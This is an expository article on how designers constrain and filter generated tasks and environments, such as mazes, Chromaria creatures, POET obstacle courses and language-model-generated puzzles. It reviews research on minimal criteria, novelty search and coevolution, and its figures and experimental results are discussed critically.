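# Hard constraints, minimal criteria and filters on generated tasks and environments

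## What does it mean to constrain a generator?

A generator is any process that produces candidates, such as game levels, computer programs, simulated environments, or exercises for training another AI system. It may be an evolutionary search, a mathematical solver or a trained model. Researchers build generators because writing this material by hand is slow, and because a learner that has mastered a fixed set of tasks learns little more from them. But much of what an unconstrained generator produces is useless, and some of it is dangerous or takes a lot of resources to try. Designers therefore limit what the generator can produce or which candidates they keep.

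A program might design mazes to train a simulated robot. Each maze is a grid of 16 by 16 cells, the size used in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022), and every cell is either wall or open floor. The robot has to get from a start to an exit while seeing only the few cells around it. There are 2^256 ways to fill such a grid, or about 10^77, so the program cannot go through them one by one and has to search.

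### How the maze program searches

Evolutionary search takes its method and vocabulary from biology. A program that evolves mazes keeps a population of them. It makes a new maze by copying one and changing the copy at random (mutation), or by combining parts of two (crossover). It then scores the new maze, and gives better mazes more offspring (selection). The score is called the maze's fitness, and the stored description that the program copies and alters is called its genome.

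Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues built a real program of this kind, called ACCEL, in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022). It starts from empty rooms, then adds or removes blocks of wall or moves the exit. Its fitness is an estimate of regret, the gap between what the best possible robot would earn in a maze and what the current robot earns there. By that definition, regret is zero in a maze that nobody can solve and in one where the robot already does as well as possible. The mazes grew more intricate as training went on. The trained robots solved nearly all the unseen test mazes, while robots trained with the next best method solved fewer than 80%.

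Fitness can also mislead. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, held the maze fixed and evolved the neural network that steers the robot. When they rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, the robots piled up in dead ends near it, and only 3 of 40 runs solved the harder of two mazes. Choosing parents at random did slightly better, with 4. Novelty search, which selects candidates for being different from earlier ones and ignores the goal, solved it in 39 of 40. It scores a candidate x by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours among present and past candidates:

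ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i from 1 to k

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour, and the distance between two robots depends on where each one ended up. Lehman and Stanley argue that a search reaches a good robot through stepping stones, which are candidates that have little value themselves but are a few small changes away from a valuable one. A search that selects only for closeness to the exit discards them.

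The search for novelty could be this free because the robot could only end up somewhere inside the walls. A program that draws mazes has no such limit. It can draw a sealed maze, where no path leads to the exit, and that maze counts as novel like any other. If the program fills half of the cells with walls at random, the start and exit will usually be in disconnected areas.

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of candidates that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites. The designer picks a few features and divides their ranges into a grid, and the algorithm keeps the best candidate it has found for each cell. Bhatt and colleagues used the number of walls and the average length of the robot's path, for a grid of 256 by 162 cells. After 100 random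 mazes, the algorithm repeatedly picks a maze from the grid, sets ten of its squares to random values, simulates the robot in the new maze and finds the cell where that maze belongs. It stores the new maze if the cell is empty or holds a maze with a lower score.

A language model can also be the generator. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write small programming puzzles and train on solving them. The model proposes a program and an input, a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output, and the model then works out one of the three from the other two. Each proposal receives a reward of 1 minus the solve rate (the share of attempts that succeed), but no reward when that rate is 0 or 1. Generating tasks has since become common practice in industry. In its report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek attributes all the substantive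 changes in its later training stages to the pipelines that synthesise data and build environments, rather than to new learning algorithms.

### Why designers add constraints

The simplest reason to constrain a generator is that many of the candidates it produces are broken. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models generate 500 practice websites with 6,842 tasks for web-browsing agents. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible; the rest had problems such as dead links and missing buttons. Checking and repairing the sites raised the figure to 94.8%. A broken task wastes a turn and also harms training, because the agent is corrected for a failure it did not cause, as the robot in a sealed maze would be.

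Another reason is to save computation. Bhatt and colleagues averaged their robot's results over 50 attempts per maze because it behaves partly at random, and they limited each attempt to 648 steps. The robot can never reach the goal in a sealed maze, so every attempt runs to the limit. Testing such a worthless candidate therefore takes 32,400 steps, the maximum for any maze.

Constraints can also serve safety. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask how a search can find good candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, such as a controller that makes a physical robot damage itself. Zhao and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem because their model's programs run on a real computer, so they reject any program that uses certain sensitive software packages.

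### Hard constraints and penalties

A hard constraint is a yes-or-no condition that a candidate must meet to be accepted, whatever its other merits. A candidate is feasible if it meets all the hard constraints and infeasible otherwise. A penalty is an amount that the program subtracts from a candidate's score for a violation, so other merits can outweigh it.

Suppose the maze program gives up to 10 points for difficulty, measured by how often the robot fails, and subtracts 3 points if no path leads to the exit. The robot always fails in a sealed maze, so that maze scores 7 and ranks above an open maze that scores 6. A hard constraint would reject the sealed maze. A penalty of 11 would rank every sealed maze below every open one, but a sealed maze could still survive wherever there was no open maze to replace it. Something like this can happen in the MAP-Elites runs of Bhatt and colleagues,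 who score a maze 1 if it is solvable and 0 if it is not. Under the replacement rule, a maze that scores 0 can still occupy an empty cell and produce offspring until a solvable maze replaces it, so solvability there is a goal of the search rather than a hard constraint.

Many systems combine hard constraints with penalties. In *Absolute Zero*, an invalid puzzle never enters the store of training tasks, which is a hard constraint, and the model also receives a reward of −1 for proposing it, which teaches it to propose fewer such puzzles. Other designs keep infeasible candidates in a separate population, as Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues (2020) did in *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* for game dungeons with unreachable areas. A minimal criterion is a hard constraint on reproduction or survival that gives candidates no credit for exceeding it. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial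 Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report that Soros and Stanley listed such a criterion among four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution.

### Where a constraint can act

The earliest place to impose a constraint is the encoding, the way a genome describes a candidate. In the mazes of Bhatt and colleagues, the genome lists only walls and open squares. The program then puts the start and the exit on the two open squares that are furthest apart, so no genome can place the exit inside a wall and nobody has to check for it. The choice of encoding can also affect the variety and quality of the results. *The Quest for Content*, a survey of game-content generation (2023), describes an experiment in which a direct encoding, with one entry for each part of the maze, produced more varied mazes, while an indirect encoding, in which the genome holds a recipe for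 building the maze, found mazes that scored better.

A constraint can also act during construction. The mazes in *Evolving Multimodal Robot Behavior via Many Stepping Stones* (2018) come from a procedure that repeatedly divides a space with a wall and leaves a single gap in each wall. As long as no later wall blocks an earlier gap, every room stays reachable. This procedure limits variety, because each division adds one room and one doorway. Exactly one route therefore connects any two rooms, and a maze with a circular route never appears. *AutoGym* (2026) similarly builds solvability into the design of tasks for language-model agents, whereas other systems test for it afterwards.

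Once a candidate exists, the program can still check it before evaluation. Searching for a path through 256 squares takes very little computation compared with simulating 32,400 steps, so it makes sense to search first. This is also the last chance to reject a dangerous candidate before the test run, when it could do harm.

By selection, the simulation has already run, so the program can use results that only a simulation provides, such as how often the robot got through. ACCEL adds a new maze to its store only if the estimated regret passes a threshold, and the store supplies both the parents of new mazes and the mazes for training. Other systems decide separately, at the very end, what to train on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes turning proposed code changes from GitHub into programming tasks. A mechanical check first accepts or rejects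 each environment. A judge then looks at how a solver did in the accepted ones and decides which are worth training on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) justifies such a second stage on the grounds that a task can run without error and still have instructions so vague that a capable agent is unlikely to solve it in the way the grader expects.

### Exact checks and proxy checks

A program can use an exact check to determine whether a maze's exit is reachable. It marks the start, then repeatedly marks every open square next to a marked one until there are no more to mark. The exit is reachable if it has been marked. Testing whether a simulated robot gets to the exit is a proxy check, which estimates the condition and can be wrong. A clumsy robot may fail in a maze that has a path, so the program rejects a good candidate (a false reject). A flaw in the simulator may also let the robot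 slip through a corner between two walls, so the program accepts a sealed maze (a false accept).

Published figures show how large such errors can be. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) excluded mazes that an established search algorithm could not solve in repeated tries. The algorithm solved each of the 60 remaining mazes at least once in 50 runs, but it solved 20 of them exactly once. If the true chance of success in such a maze is 1 in 50, all 50 runs fail about 36% of the time (0.98^50), so a 50-run test would discard roughly a third of solvable mazes this hard. Whether that matters depends on what the mazes are for, but hard, solvable mazes are often the ones a designer most wants.

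False accepts can be just as common. Zhao and colleagues want only deterministic programs, which give the same output every time they run on the same input. No finite number of runs can prove this in general, and they used two to save computing time. A program that gives one answer 90% of the time and a second answer the other 10% will give the same answer on both runs 82% of the time.

A proxy does less damage if it only selects which candidates to test in full. Bhatt and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how the robot would behave in a maze, so that they could simulate fewer mazes. Its detailed predictions were poor, and only 0.06% of the mazes it placed on the grid belonged in the exact cell it predicted. The method still beat plain MAP-Elites, since no maze entered the final collection without being simulated. This check protects against false accepts but not false rejections,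 because a good maze that the network underrates is never simulated.

An exact check is exact about the condition as stated, which may not be the condition the designer intended. A path one square wide satisfies "the exit is reachable" even if the robot is too wide to fit through it. In *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate computer screens, each generated task comes with a checker that must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a finished example. That rule is easy to test. It is harder to test whether the checker captures what the instruction asks for, and a separate stage handles this. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checkers written by language models, using correct but unusual solutions to expose false rejects and deliberate attacks to expose false accepts. Language-model judges, which accept or grade candidates directly, are proxy checks too.

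### When the search is strong

An error rate measured on ordinary candidates can understate the errors that occur under search pressure, the strength with which a process favours high-scoring candidates. If the simulated robot wrongly passes one sealed maze in a thousand, this is hardly a problem among a thousand random mazes. But a search that tries a million sealed mazes will get about a thousand of them past the check, and if sealed mazes also score well for difficulty, selection will breed from those. Their offspring inherit the quirk that got them past the check.

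Reward specifications fail in a similar way. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt over and over. Constraints might do better in one respect, because a correct test for a path rejects every sealed maze, however strong the search. But a strong search can still find a maze that passes the test and is useless for another reason, such as having the exit right beside the start.

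For every kind of constraint, we should ask whether it holds when the search is strong and how many good candidates it excludes. Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search, one that keeps producing new things without a fixed goal, so that its products are safe. They offered few confident recommendations. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that constraints may stop working as such a system changes, so somebody has to keep revising them.

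## How strict should a minimal criterion be?

Novelty search works less well in a maze with a gap in its outer wall, because robots can leave and every new spot they reach outside counts as novel. The search then spends much of its effort on robots that wander off. *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) proposed minimal criteria novelty search as a remedy. Robots that meet a criterion, such as staying inside the maze, keep their novelty scores, while the rest score zero and the algorithm does not select them for reproduction.

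After deciding what to test, the designer has to choose how hard the test should be. If it is too easy, the search still spends time on useless candidates, but a test that is too hard removes stepping stones that novelty search would have kept.

### The argument from biology

Lehman and Stanley described evolution as a process that keeps discovering new ways to meet the same minimal requirements, to survive and reproduce, which every successful organism meets. Most evolutionary algorithms instead treat it as a contest that the fittest win. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, repeat one of Lehman and Stanley's examples, that "grass does not preclude grasshoppers". Both organisms meet the requirements, and it makes no sense to ask which is better. Hamidi and Deacon also apply the idea inside a single organism. Body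 temperature has lethal limits, so an animal has to keep it within bounds and gains nothing by maximising it.

If this is right, a trait that brings no advantage, and that competition would have eliminated, can persist as long as the organism still meets the criterion, and it may later become the starting point for something useful. One weakness of the argument is that organisms that all manage to reproduce still compete for food and space. It also gives no basis for deciding how strict an artificial criterion should be.

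Lehman and Stanley tested their method on two maze tasks, where it evolved solutions more consistently than both plain novelty search and a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. They also warned that until some candidate meets the criterion, every candidate scores zero, so the search is effectively random.

A strict minimal criterion can easily leave a random starting population with no passing candidates. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) evolved controllers for a group of robots that have to take turns at a single charging station. Only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials. If the criterion were that one robot survives, a starting population of 100 random controllers would contain no passing candidate about 37% of the time (0.99^100). The usual solution is to evolve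 a passing candidate first and start the search from it. Even then, a strict criterion can use up many evaluations, because most mutations of a passing candidate may fail.

### Raising the bar during the run

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen tried to avoid these problems with a bar that starts low and rises, a method they call progressive minimal criteria novelty search. It needs an ordinary fitness score alongside the novelty score. The criterion is a minimum fitness, which starts at the lowest possible value, so every candidate passes at first. In each generation g the program computes a new minimum:

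mc(g) = mc(g−1) + S · max(0, v(g) − mc(g−1))

Here v(g) is the fitness below which a chosen percentage of the current population falls. They set that percentage to 50%, which makes v(g) the median, and S to 0.25, so the bar moves a quarter of the way towards the median each time. If the bar is at 0.20 and the median is 0.60, the new bar is 0.30. If the median then drops to 0.25, the bar stays at 0.30, because it never goes down.

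Whether the rising bar helped depended on the measure of novelty. The first measure used the number of survivors in each group of robots and their average energy. With this measure, plain novelty search found good controllers, and the rising bar reached similar scores. The second measure added the robots' speed and their distance from the station. Plain novelty search then found many new ways of moving around, but in almost all of them at most one robot survived. The rising bar led to significantly better controllers, and the search still covered the same broad range of behaviours. However, a weighted sum of 75% novelty and 25% fitness, with no bar, also beat plain novelty search.

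*Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) later compared several methods in six mazes and found the rising criterion "generally ineffective". It did better than plain novelty search in two mazes where getting closer to the exit is usually progress, and worse in two highly deceptive ones. Fitness was closeness to the exit, so the criterion removed robots that had started on the long way round and were still far from the exit. Novelty search is supposed to keep such robots as stepping stones. The two methods that solved the mazes most often had no cut-off. One added novelty and fitness with equal weights, and the other treated them as separate objectives. The comparison did not include the original method, which uses a fixed criterion.

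Unlike Lehman and Stanley's criterion, a threshold that follows the median compares candidates with each other, so a candidate that would have passed ten generations ago can fail today because the others have improved. This brings back the competition that their criterion was meant to replace.

### A world with an adjustable criterion

Isolating the effect of strictness requires a world where the criterion is a single adjustable number and nothing else determines who reproduces. Chromaria, the simulated world that Soros and Stanley built in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2014), comes close to this. It is a flat white area with a coloured border, and its creatures are small shapes with coloured bodies. Each creature has a neural network that uses 100 colour sensors and a compass to decide whether to turn, move forward or plant itself. Both the network and the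 body evolve.

A creature plants successfully if its colours are close enough to those of the ground under its sensors. It then joins a queue of parents and reproduces when its turn comes, without having to outperform other creatures. A creature that tries in the wrong place, or never tries, leaves no offspring. The first creature also has to meet this criterion, so Soros and Stanley ran a separate novelty search to find one that could.

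Planted bodies stay in the world, and later creatures can plant on top of them, so each new body colour creates new ground to match. In their first experiment, Soros and Stanley kept the same criterion but prevented the creatures from sensing each other, so that only the original border and background counted. None of these ten runs grew much beyond the starting state. The creatures' paths varied less than half as much as in ten normal runs, measured by the variance of their positions. The same criterion can thus produce growth or stagnation, depending on whether evolution keeps creating new ways to meet it.

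In the version of Chromaria used for the strictness experiment, a newborn could pass the colour-matching test by planting at once, because it starts life on top of its parent's planted body, which usually has much the same colours as its own. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, therefore void any planting attempt in a creature's first 25 time steps. Soros and Stanley had earlier eliminated creatures that tried to plant within a small distance of their starting point. In both cases the designers wanted creatures that could find a suitable place, but the colour test did not require any searching, so someone had to notice the gap and add a rule. Because the newer rule counts time instead of distance, as written it would still accept a creature that turned on the spot for 25 steps and then planted.

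### Fifty runs at four levels of strictness

Soros and colleagues ran Chromaria 50 times from the same first creature. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. The runs differed in how closely a creature had to match the ground to reproduce, and in ten of them every creature reproduced regardless of what it did.

| Required match | Runs | Colour bins filled, out of 216 | Mean number of separate clusters | What happened |
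|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (strict) | 10 | 51 | 1.34 | The world hardly changed |
| 87.5% (moderate) | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% (forgiving) | 10 | 216 | 8.59 | Fast change and the widest range of behaviour |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.16 | Disorder at first, then the world stopped changing |

Both measures describe body colour. Every 250 reproductions, the program sorted the creatures in the parent queue into 216 bins by the amounts of red, green and blue in their bodies, with six ranges for each colour. The number of bins filled counts every bin that held at least one creature at some point in the run, so it shows how much of the range of colours the creatures covered.

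The number of clusters describes the population at a single moment. Two filled bins belong to the same cluster if a chain of neighbouring filled bins connects them. A population of similar creatures forms one cluster, and one that has split into distinct colour groups forms several. Soros and colleagues note that the count would also be 1 if all 216 bins were full, but the queue holds at most 100 creatures, so the bins cannot all be full at once. A high count means that the creatures are scattered, but it does not distinguish separate groups from disorder.

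With the strict criterion, evolution stayed close to the magenta and blue of the first creature. With the moderate criterion, it visited more than three times as many colours, while the population at any one time remained almost as orderly. This is the experiment's clearest result, and it supports the paper's conclusion that a strict criterion acts much like strong selection for fitness and makes a population converge.

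A strict criterion can still have a high pass rate. In all the runs with a criterion, including the strict ones, the share of creatures that planted successfully rose steadily and roughly doubled. In the strict runs, the creatures had become good at one narrow way of passing. A designer who watched only the pass rate would have thought the population was healthy and might even have made the criterion stricter.

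### Why the runs without a criterion stopped

Without a minimal criterion, evolution came to a halt because creatures that had lost the ability to plant could still reproduce. Planting requires a network that gives the right signal, and random mutations often damage that ability. A criterion stops the damage from spreading by preventing those creatures from leaving offspring. Without it, the ability decayed over many generations until no creature in the breeding population gave the signal to plant, although planting would have succeeded every time, and crashing into walls became common.

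These runs stagnated in a limited sense. Only creatures that try to plant leave a body behind, so once they stopped trying, no new bodies appeared and the visible world froze, but the colours in the parent queue remained as scattered as before. By the two colour measures, the runs without a criterion look like a more extreme version of the forgiving runs. However, the rate of successful planting fell to zero in the runs without a criterion and rose in the forgiving runs.

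The comparison also changes three things at once. In the runs without a criterion, Soros and colleagues dropped the colour match and the 25-step rule, and let creatures reproduce without ever trying to plant. Any of these changes could have caused the collapse.

How Soros and Stanley calculate a match hints at which mattered. Their program sorts the pixels of the body and of the ground into eight colours, works out the share of each colour, and adds up the differences between the two sets of shares. They treated this sum as a number out of 8, so a total difference of less than 1 counted as a match of at least 87.5%. But two sets of shares that each add up to 1 can differ by at most 2. The difference must be below 0.4 to pass the strict criterion, 1 to pass the moderate one and 2 to pass the forgiving one. A creature that is 70% blue and 30% white differs from pure blue ground by 0.3 + 0.3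 = 0.6, so it passes the moderate test and fails the strict one. The forgiving test rejects only a creature that has no colour in common with the ground under its sensors.

The forgiving criterion was therefore a very weak test of colour. It mainly required waiting 25 steps and then asking to plant, which was enough to preserve the ability to plant for 350,000 reproductions. This suggests that the ability needed protection but that a close colour match was not essential. Confirming this would require running Chromaria without the colour test but with the other rules unchanged.

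There are also signs that some creatures evolved easier ways to meet the criterion than looking for matching ground, the skill it was supposed to require. In the later stages of the moderate runs, the ground became so colourful that its colours were hard to use as signals. Some creatures then ignored the colours, moved in a smooth arc and planted when they reached a certain compass heading.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

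All of this evidence comes from one artificial world and one criterion. Soros and colleagues also devised the two colour measures themselves, because the established statistics track how long advantageous genes persist, and no gene gives an advantage in a world where everyone reproduces. But the criterion restricts body colour directly. In the strict runs a creature can plant only on ground that closely resembles it, so colours can change only in small steps. This would produce some of the rise from 51 bins to 216 even if strictness had no wider effect on evolution. The researchers' observations of behaviour are better evidence about any wider effect, though they are descriptions and not measurements.

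Four settings are also too few to locate the best one. The forgiving runs had the most varied behaviour, but the moderate runs were more orderly, so the choice between them depends on what the designer wants. Soros's doctoral dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018), describes experiments on the proposed conditions, also in Chromaria. Researchers also do not agree on what would count as success. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) lists the minimal criterion among the proposed conditions for open-ended evolution and notes that the field still has no clear definition of the term.

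*Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (Kachler and Miras, 2023) simulated 30 spider-shaped robots, some predators and the rest prey, and repeated the experiment ten times. A predator reproduced when it caught a prey. When a predator died of hunger, the nearest prey reproduced if it was close enough. Predators thus had to do something specific to reproduce, while prey only had to be in the right place at the right moment.

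A third of all new controllers were random and the rest came from parents. If inheritance made no difference, about 66% of successful predators would have had an inherited controller. In fact 72.5% did, so the predators had improved. Among the prey that predators caught, 65% had an inherited controller, so inheritance gave the prey no protection. Predators also closed in on prey at an average of 1.95 cm per second, while prey moved away from predators at only 0.67 cm per second.

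Kachler and Miras conclude that open-ended evolution in their system depended on an explicit criterion for reproduction. They acknowledge that predators could starve whereas prey did not age, and that the experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of the criterion. The prey also had a criterion, which further weakens the comparison. It favoured staying near predators, but the experimenters measured how well prey escaped, so it is unsurprising that the prey did not get better at escaping. The study is a second case in which a criterion preserved the behaviour it required, but it cannot confirm the Chromaria result because Kachler and Miras did not vary how strict the criterion was.

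The strictness experiment therefore suggests that a criterion should require an ability that random changes would otherwise destroy, and that requiring much more does harm. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system with a lenient criterion of this kind. The system evolves language models by merging existing ones, and many mergers produce a model that can no longer write coherent text. Its criterion for models removes only these, which might otherwise survive by outputting random characters that happen to be correct answers. The system also evolves tasks. If no model in the population can solve a task, the system replaces it with the task it came from, so the strictness of this second criterion changes as the models do.

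## Can tasks and solvers set each other's minimal criteria?

In Chromaria, a person had to choose how closely a creature must match the ground, and Soros and colleagues found that a poor choice could stop evolution. Brant and Stanley (2017) avoided such a setting in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* by evolving mazes alongside the neural networks that steer robots through them, and using each population to test the other. A maze may reproduce if at least one robot solves it, and a robot may reproduce if it solves at least one maze.

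### How the bar moves by itself

As with other strict criteria, the search has to start from candidates that already pass, which here means robots that can solve at least one of the starting mazes. The program then mutates mazes and adds each new one to the population if any current robot can reach its exit. It also mutates robots and keeps each new one that solves at least one current maze. Solving more than one maze gives a robot no advantage. When a population outgrows its maximum size, the program removes the oldest members, regardless of how good they are.

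Suppose the robots can solve mazes with three turns, and a mutation produces a maze with four. The new maze survives only if one of the robots solves it. If one does, a mutated robot that solves only the four-turn maze now survives too, though it would have failed a generation earlier. One of its descendants may then solve a maze with five turns. The rule stays the same, but every addition to one population changes what the other has to do to meet it.

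In a single run, the mazes became more complex and the robots continued to solve them. Brant and Stanley's method produced a wide range of maze layouts and successful routes without the measure of novel behaviour or the archive of earlier candidates that novelty search needs. Later versions let the mazes grow without a size limit and applied the method to the bodies and controllers of simulated walking robots.

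However, the method does not favour harder mazes. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out that complexity can rise only through drift, the build-up of random changes that do not affect selection. Drift from a very simple maze mostly leads to more complicated ones, because there is little to remove, but progress is slow and not guaranteed to continue.

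### Why easy mazes could take over

A robot can qualify by solving any maze, so all the robots can qualify on the same easy one. Robots that solve only that maze reproduce as freely as robots that solve hard ones, and may come to fill the population. Few robots could then solve a harder maze, so harder mazes would fail their own criterion and both populations would stop changing.

*Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report, describes Stanley's remedy, which was to make each maze a limited resource. He capped the number of robots that could reproduce by solving it. Once enough robots have qualified on a maze, the others have to solve a different one. With M mazes and a cap of c, at most c × M robots can qualify. For example, with 20 mazes and a cap of 5, at most 100 robots can qualify, and only 5 of them can do so on the easiest maze.

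The cap kept the populations diverse without the genome comparisons commonly used to stop similar candidates from crowding out the rest. It brings back some of the competition that Lehman and Stanley wanted to avoid. But the robots compete for places rather than for the highest score, so a robot can escape the competition by solving a maze that few others solve.

The cap applies to each maze separately, which leaves a gap, at least in principle. Ten near-copies of an easy maze would offer 50 places, and each copy would meet its own criterion as soon as one robot solved it. The remedy therefore works only if mutation keeps the mazes reasonably different.

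### Not too easy, not too hard

Wang and colleagues had a more basic objection to the original rule. Brant and Stanley's program immediately deletes any maze that no robot can solve yet, even if the maze is only slightly too hard and one of the robots could learn to solve it with practice. POET, Wang and colleagues' algorithm, can keep such a maze because it gives credit for partial success and then trains the solver.

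The tasks in POET are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground for a simulated two-legged walker. A course's genome is a short list of numbers, such as the smallest and largest gap width. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls the walker and keeps training on that course. The agent earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 for a fall. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the agent reaches the end with at least 230 points.

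At regular intervals, the program creates new courses in this order:

1. It selects as parents the courses on which their own agents score at least 200.
2. It makes 512 altered copies of these courses and gives each one a copy of its parent's agent.
3. It keeps a new course only if that agent scores between 50 and 300 on it.
4. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, calculated as in novelty search but from genomes instead of behaviour.
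5. Starting with the most novel course, it tries out the agents from all the active courses, both as they are and after one step of training, and gives the new course the best of them.
6. It applies the limits of 50 and 300 again, in case the better agent has shown the course to be too easy, and admits the course if it passes.
7. When there are too many courses, it removes the oldest.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about step 4. In its description of the experiments, courses with lower scores get priority, which would favour harder courses over unusual ones.

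The range of accepted scores is wide. A course passes if the agent already solves it with 280 points, or if the agent earns only 60 and stops well short of the end. Agents that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch on five hard courses scored below the lower limit. They learned to stop in front of dangerous obstacles, and the best score on each course was between 13.6 and 39.6. On flat ground, an agent that shuffled along on its knees eventually reached 309, which is above the upper limit.

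Step 3 uses only the parent's agent, so the program deletes a course on which that agent scores 40, even if another agent in the population would have scored 250. Step 3 is probably limited in this way to save computation. Step 5 trains every agent for one step, and each training step takes 512 simulated walks. With 20 active courses, that is more than 10,000 walks for each new course, so it makes sense to discard most courses before step 5.

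Wang and colleagues ran POET three times, for about ten days each on 256 processor cores. The hardest courses it solved had gaps at least twice as wide as those in the standard hard version of the task, as well as taller stumps and much rougher ground. On average, POET needed 2,178 rounds of training to solve one of these courses after creating it, so Brant and Stanley's rule would presumably have deleted most of them as soon as they were created.

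These results do not isolate the effect of the acceptance rule, because Wang and colleagues did not run POET without it. They did run POET without transfer, the exchange of agents between courses, and it solved none of the hardest courses.

### Removing the criterion, and moving it to another game

Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, removed the criterion in a version of POET called PINSKY. Its tasks are levels of a simple video game where the player must carry a key to a door while monsters chase it. Because points are rare in this game, PINSKY uses two reference players instead of score limits. A level is too easy if a player moving at random can win it, and too hard if a tree-search program, which plans by simulating possible moves, cannot win it with 40 milliseconds per decision.

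Neither reference player learns during the run, so this criterion stays fixed. A level that no current agent can win is still acceptable if the tree search can win it, so Wang and colleagues' objection doesn't apply. But the tree search is a proxy for solvability, and its performance varies, so it will reject some solvable levels.

Dharna and colleagues left out the minimal criterion in two runs, one with a single door in each level and one with several. In both runs, most of the levels came to resemble each other. The share of levels that the agents solved fell back to where it had been before an earlier improvement to the reward. In the run with several doors, 83% of all transfers were between levels of one type. They conclude that the criterion had helped maintain a variety of levels, which transfer could then exploit.

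The result comes from only two runs, and part of it follows directly from removing the test. Without the test, the population can include levels that nobody can solve, which lower the share of solved levels even if the agents are just as good. The measure of variety compares the proportions of six features, such as monsters, walls and path lengths, but not their total amounts, so it can put a nearly empty level and a crowded one in the same type.

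Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022), in *Watts*, tried POET's score limits in such a game, using mazes. An agent that reached the goal after M steps, out of a maximum of 500, received a reward of 1 − M/500. They accepted a new maze if the parent's agent earned between 0.1 and 0.9 on it. After 10,000 rounds, only about 1 in 800 attempts at reproduction had succeeded, and nearly all the rejected mazes had counted as too hard.

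This is because the agent earns between 0.1 and 0.9 under the formula only if it reaches the goal in 50 to 450 steps, and an agent that almost gets there earns nothing. Without partial credit, an environment counts as "not too hard" only if the agent already solves it, which is the rule that Wang and colleagues wanted to relax. The rule is even stricter here than in Brant and Stanley's version, because only the parent's agent counts.

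The upper limit also caused trouble when Dharna and colleagues rebuilt the original walking task. Agents that always responded the same way to the same situation quickly scored above the upper limit on flat ground but struggled to exceed the lower limit on more complicated courses. The system then stopped adding difficult courses. Training agents with some randomness in their actions solved the problem. Score limits therefore seem to work only when a slightly harder course produces a slightly lower score and the agent's skills carry over from one course to the next.

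### Language models and tasks that evolve together

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, from Sakana AI, applies the idea to language models. Its system, AC/DC, maintains 16 models and up to 250 active tasks for 50 generations. It starts with at least three variants of one base model, such as a general, a programming and a mathematics variant.

In each generation, the program creates eight new models, each merged from two parents. It subtracts the base model's parameters from each parent's, which leaves the changes from that parent's extra training. It then adds a weighted mix of these changes to the base model and slightly perturbs the result. The program tests each new model on the active tasks and records which ones it passes and fails.

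AC/DC also filters out incoherent models, which could otherwise survive on lucky guesses. A language-model judge reads a new model's answers to three random tasks, and the program discards the model if the text is gibberish. Lucky guesses matter because AC/DC keeps the model with the highest score and fills most of the other places with models that solve tasks on which better models fail. One of the starting tasks is a multiple-choice question, and its marking code only compares the answer with a single letter. If better models get such a question wrong, a broken model that happens to output the right letter appears to have a rare skill.

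The researchers removed parts of AC/DC one at a time and measured coverage, the percentage of benchmark questions that at least one of the chosen models answers correctly:

| Part removed | Coverage with 3 models | Coverage with 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.82 | 69.00 |
| Filter against incoherent models | 58.43 | 68.12 |
| Selection for unusual skills | 58.36 | 67.82 |
| Mutation of models | 59.66 | 67.81 |
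| Check that new tasks are novel | 60.32 | 68.63 |
| All of these | 58.46 | 61.98 |

Removing the filter lowered coverage by 2.39 points with three models and 0.88 with eight. The paper calls the filter one of the two most critical components, but with eight models, removing mutation lowered coverage more. The filter's effect is also modest compared with that of other choices. In a separate experiment with a different family of models, leaving out one of the four starting tasks raised coverage by 1.93 points with three models and 1.38 with eight.

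The tasks change every five generations. A larger language model receives an existing task and an instruction to make it harder, easier or different, depending on how many of the current models solve it. It writes the new task and the code that marks the answers, then tries to solve the task itself and corrects any errors it finds. A judge removes tasks that are too similar to earlier ones.

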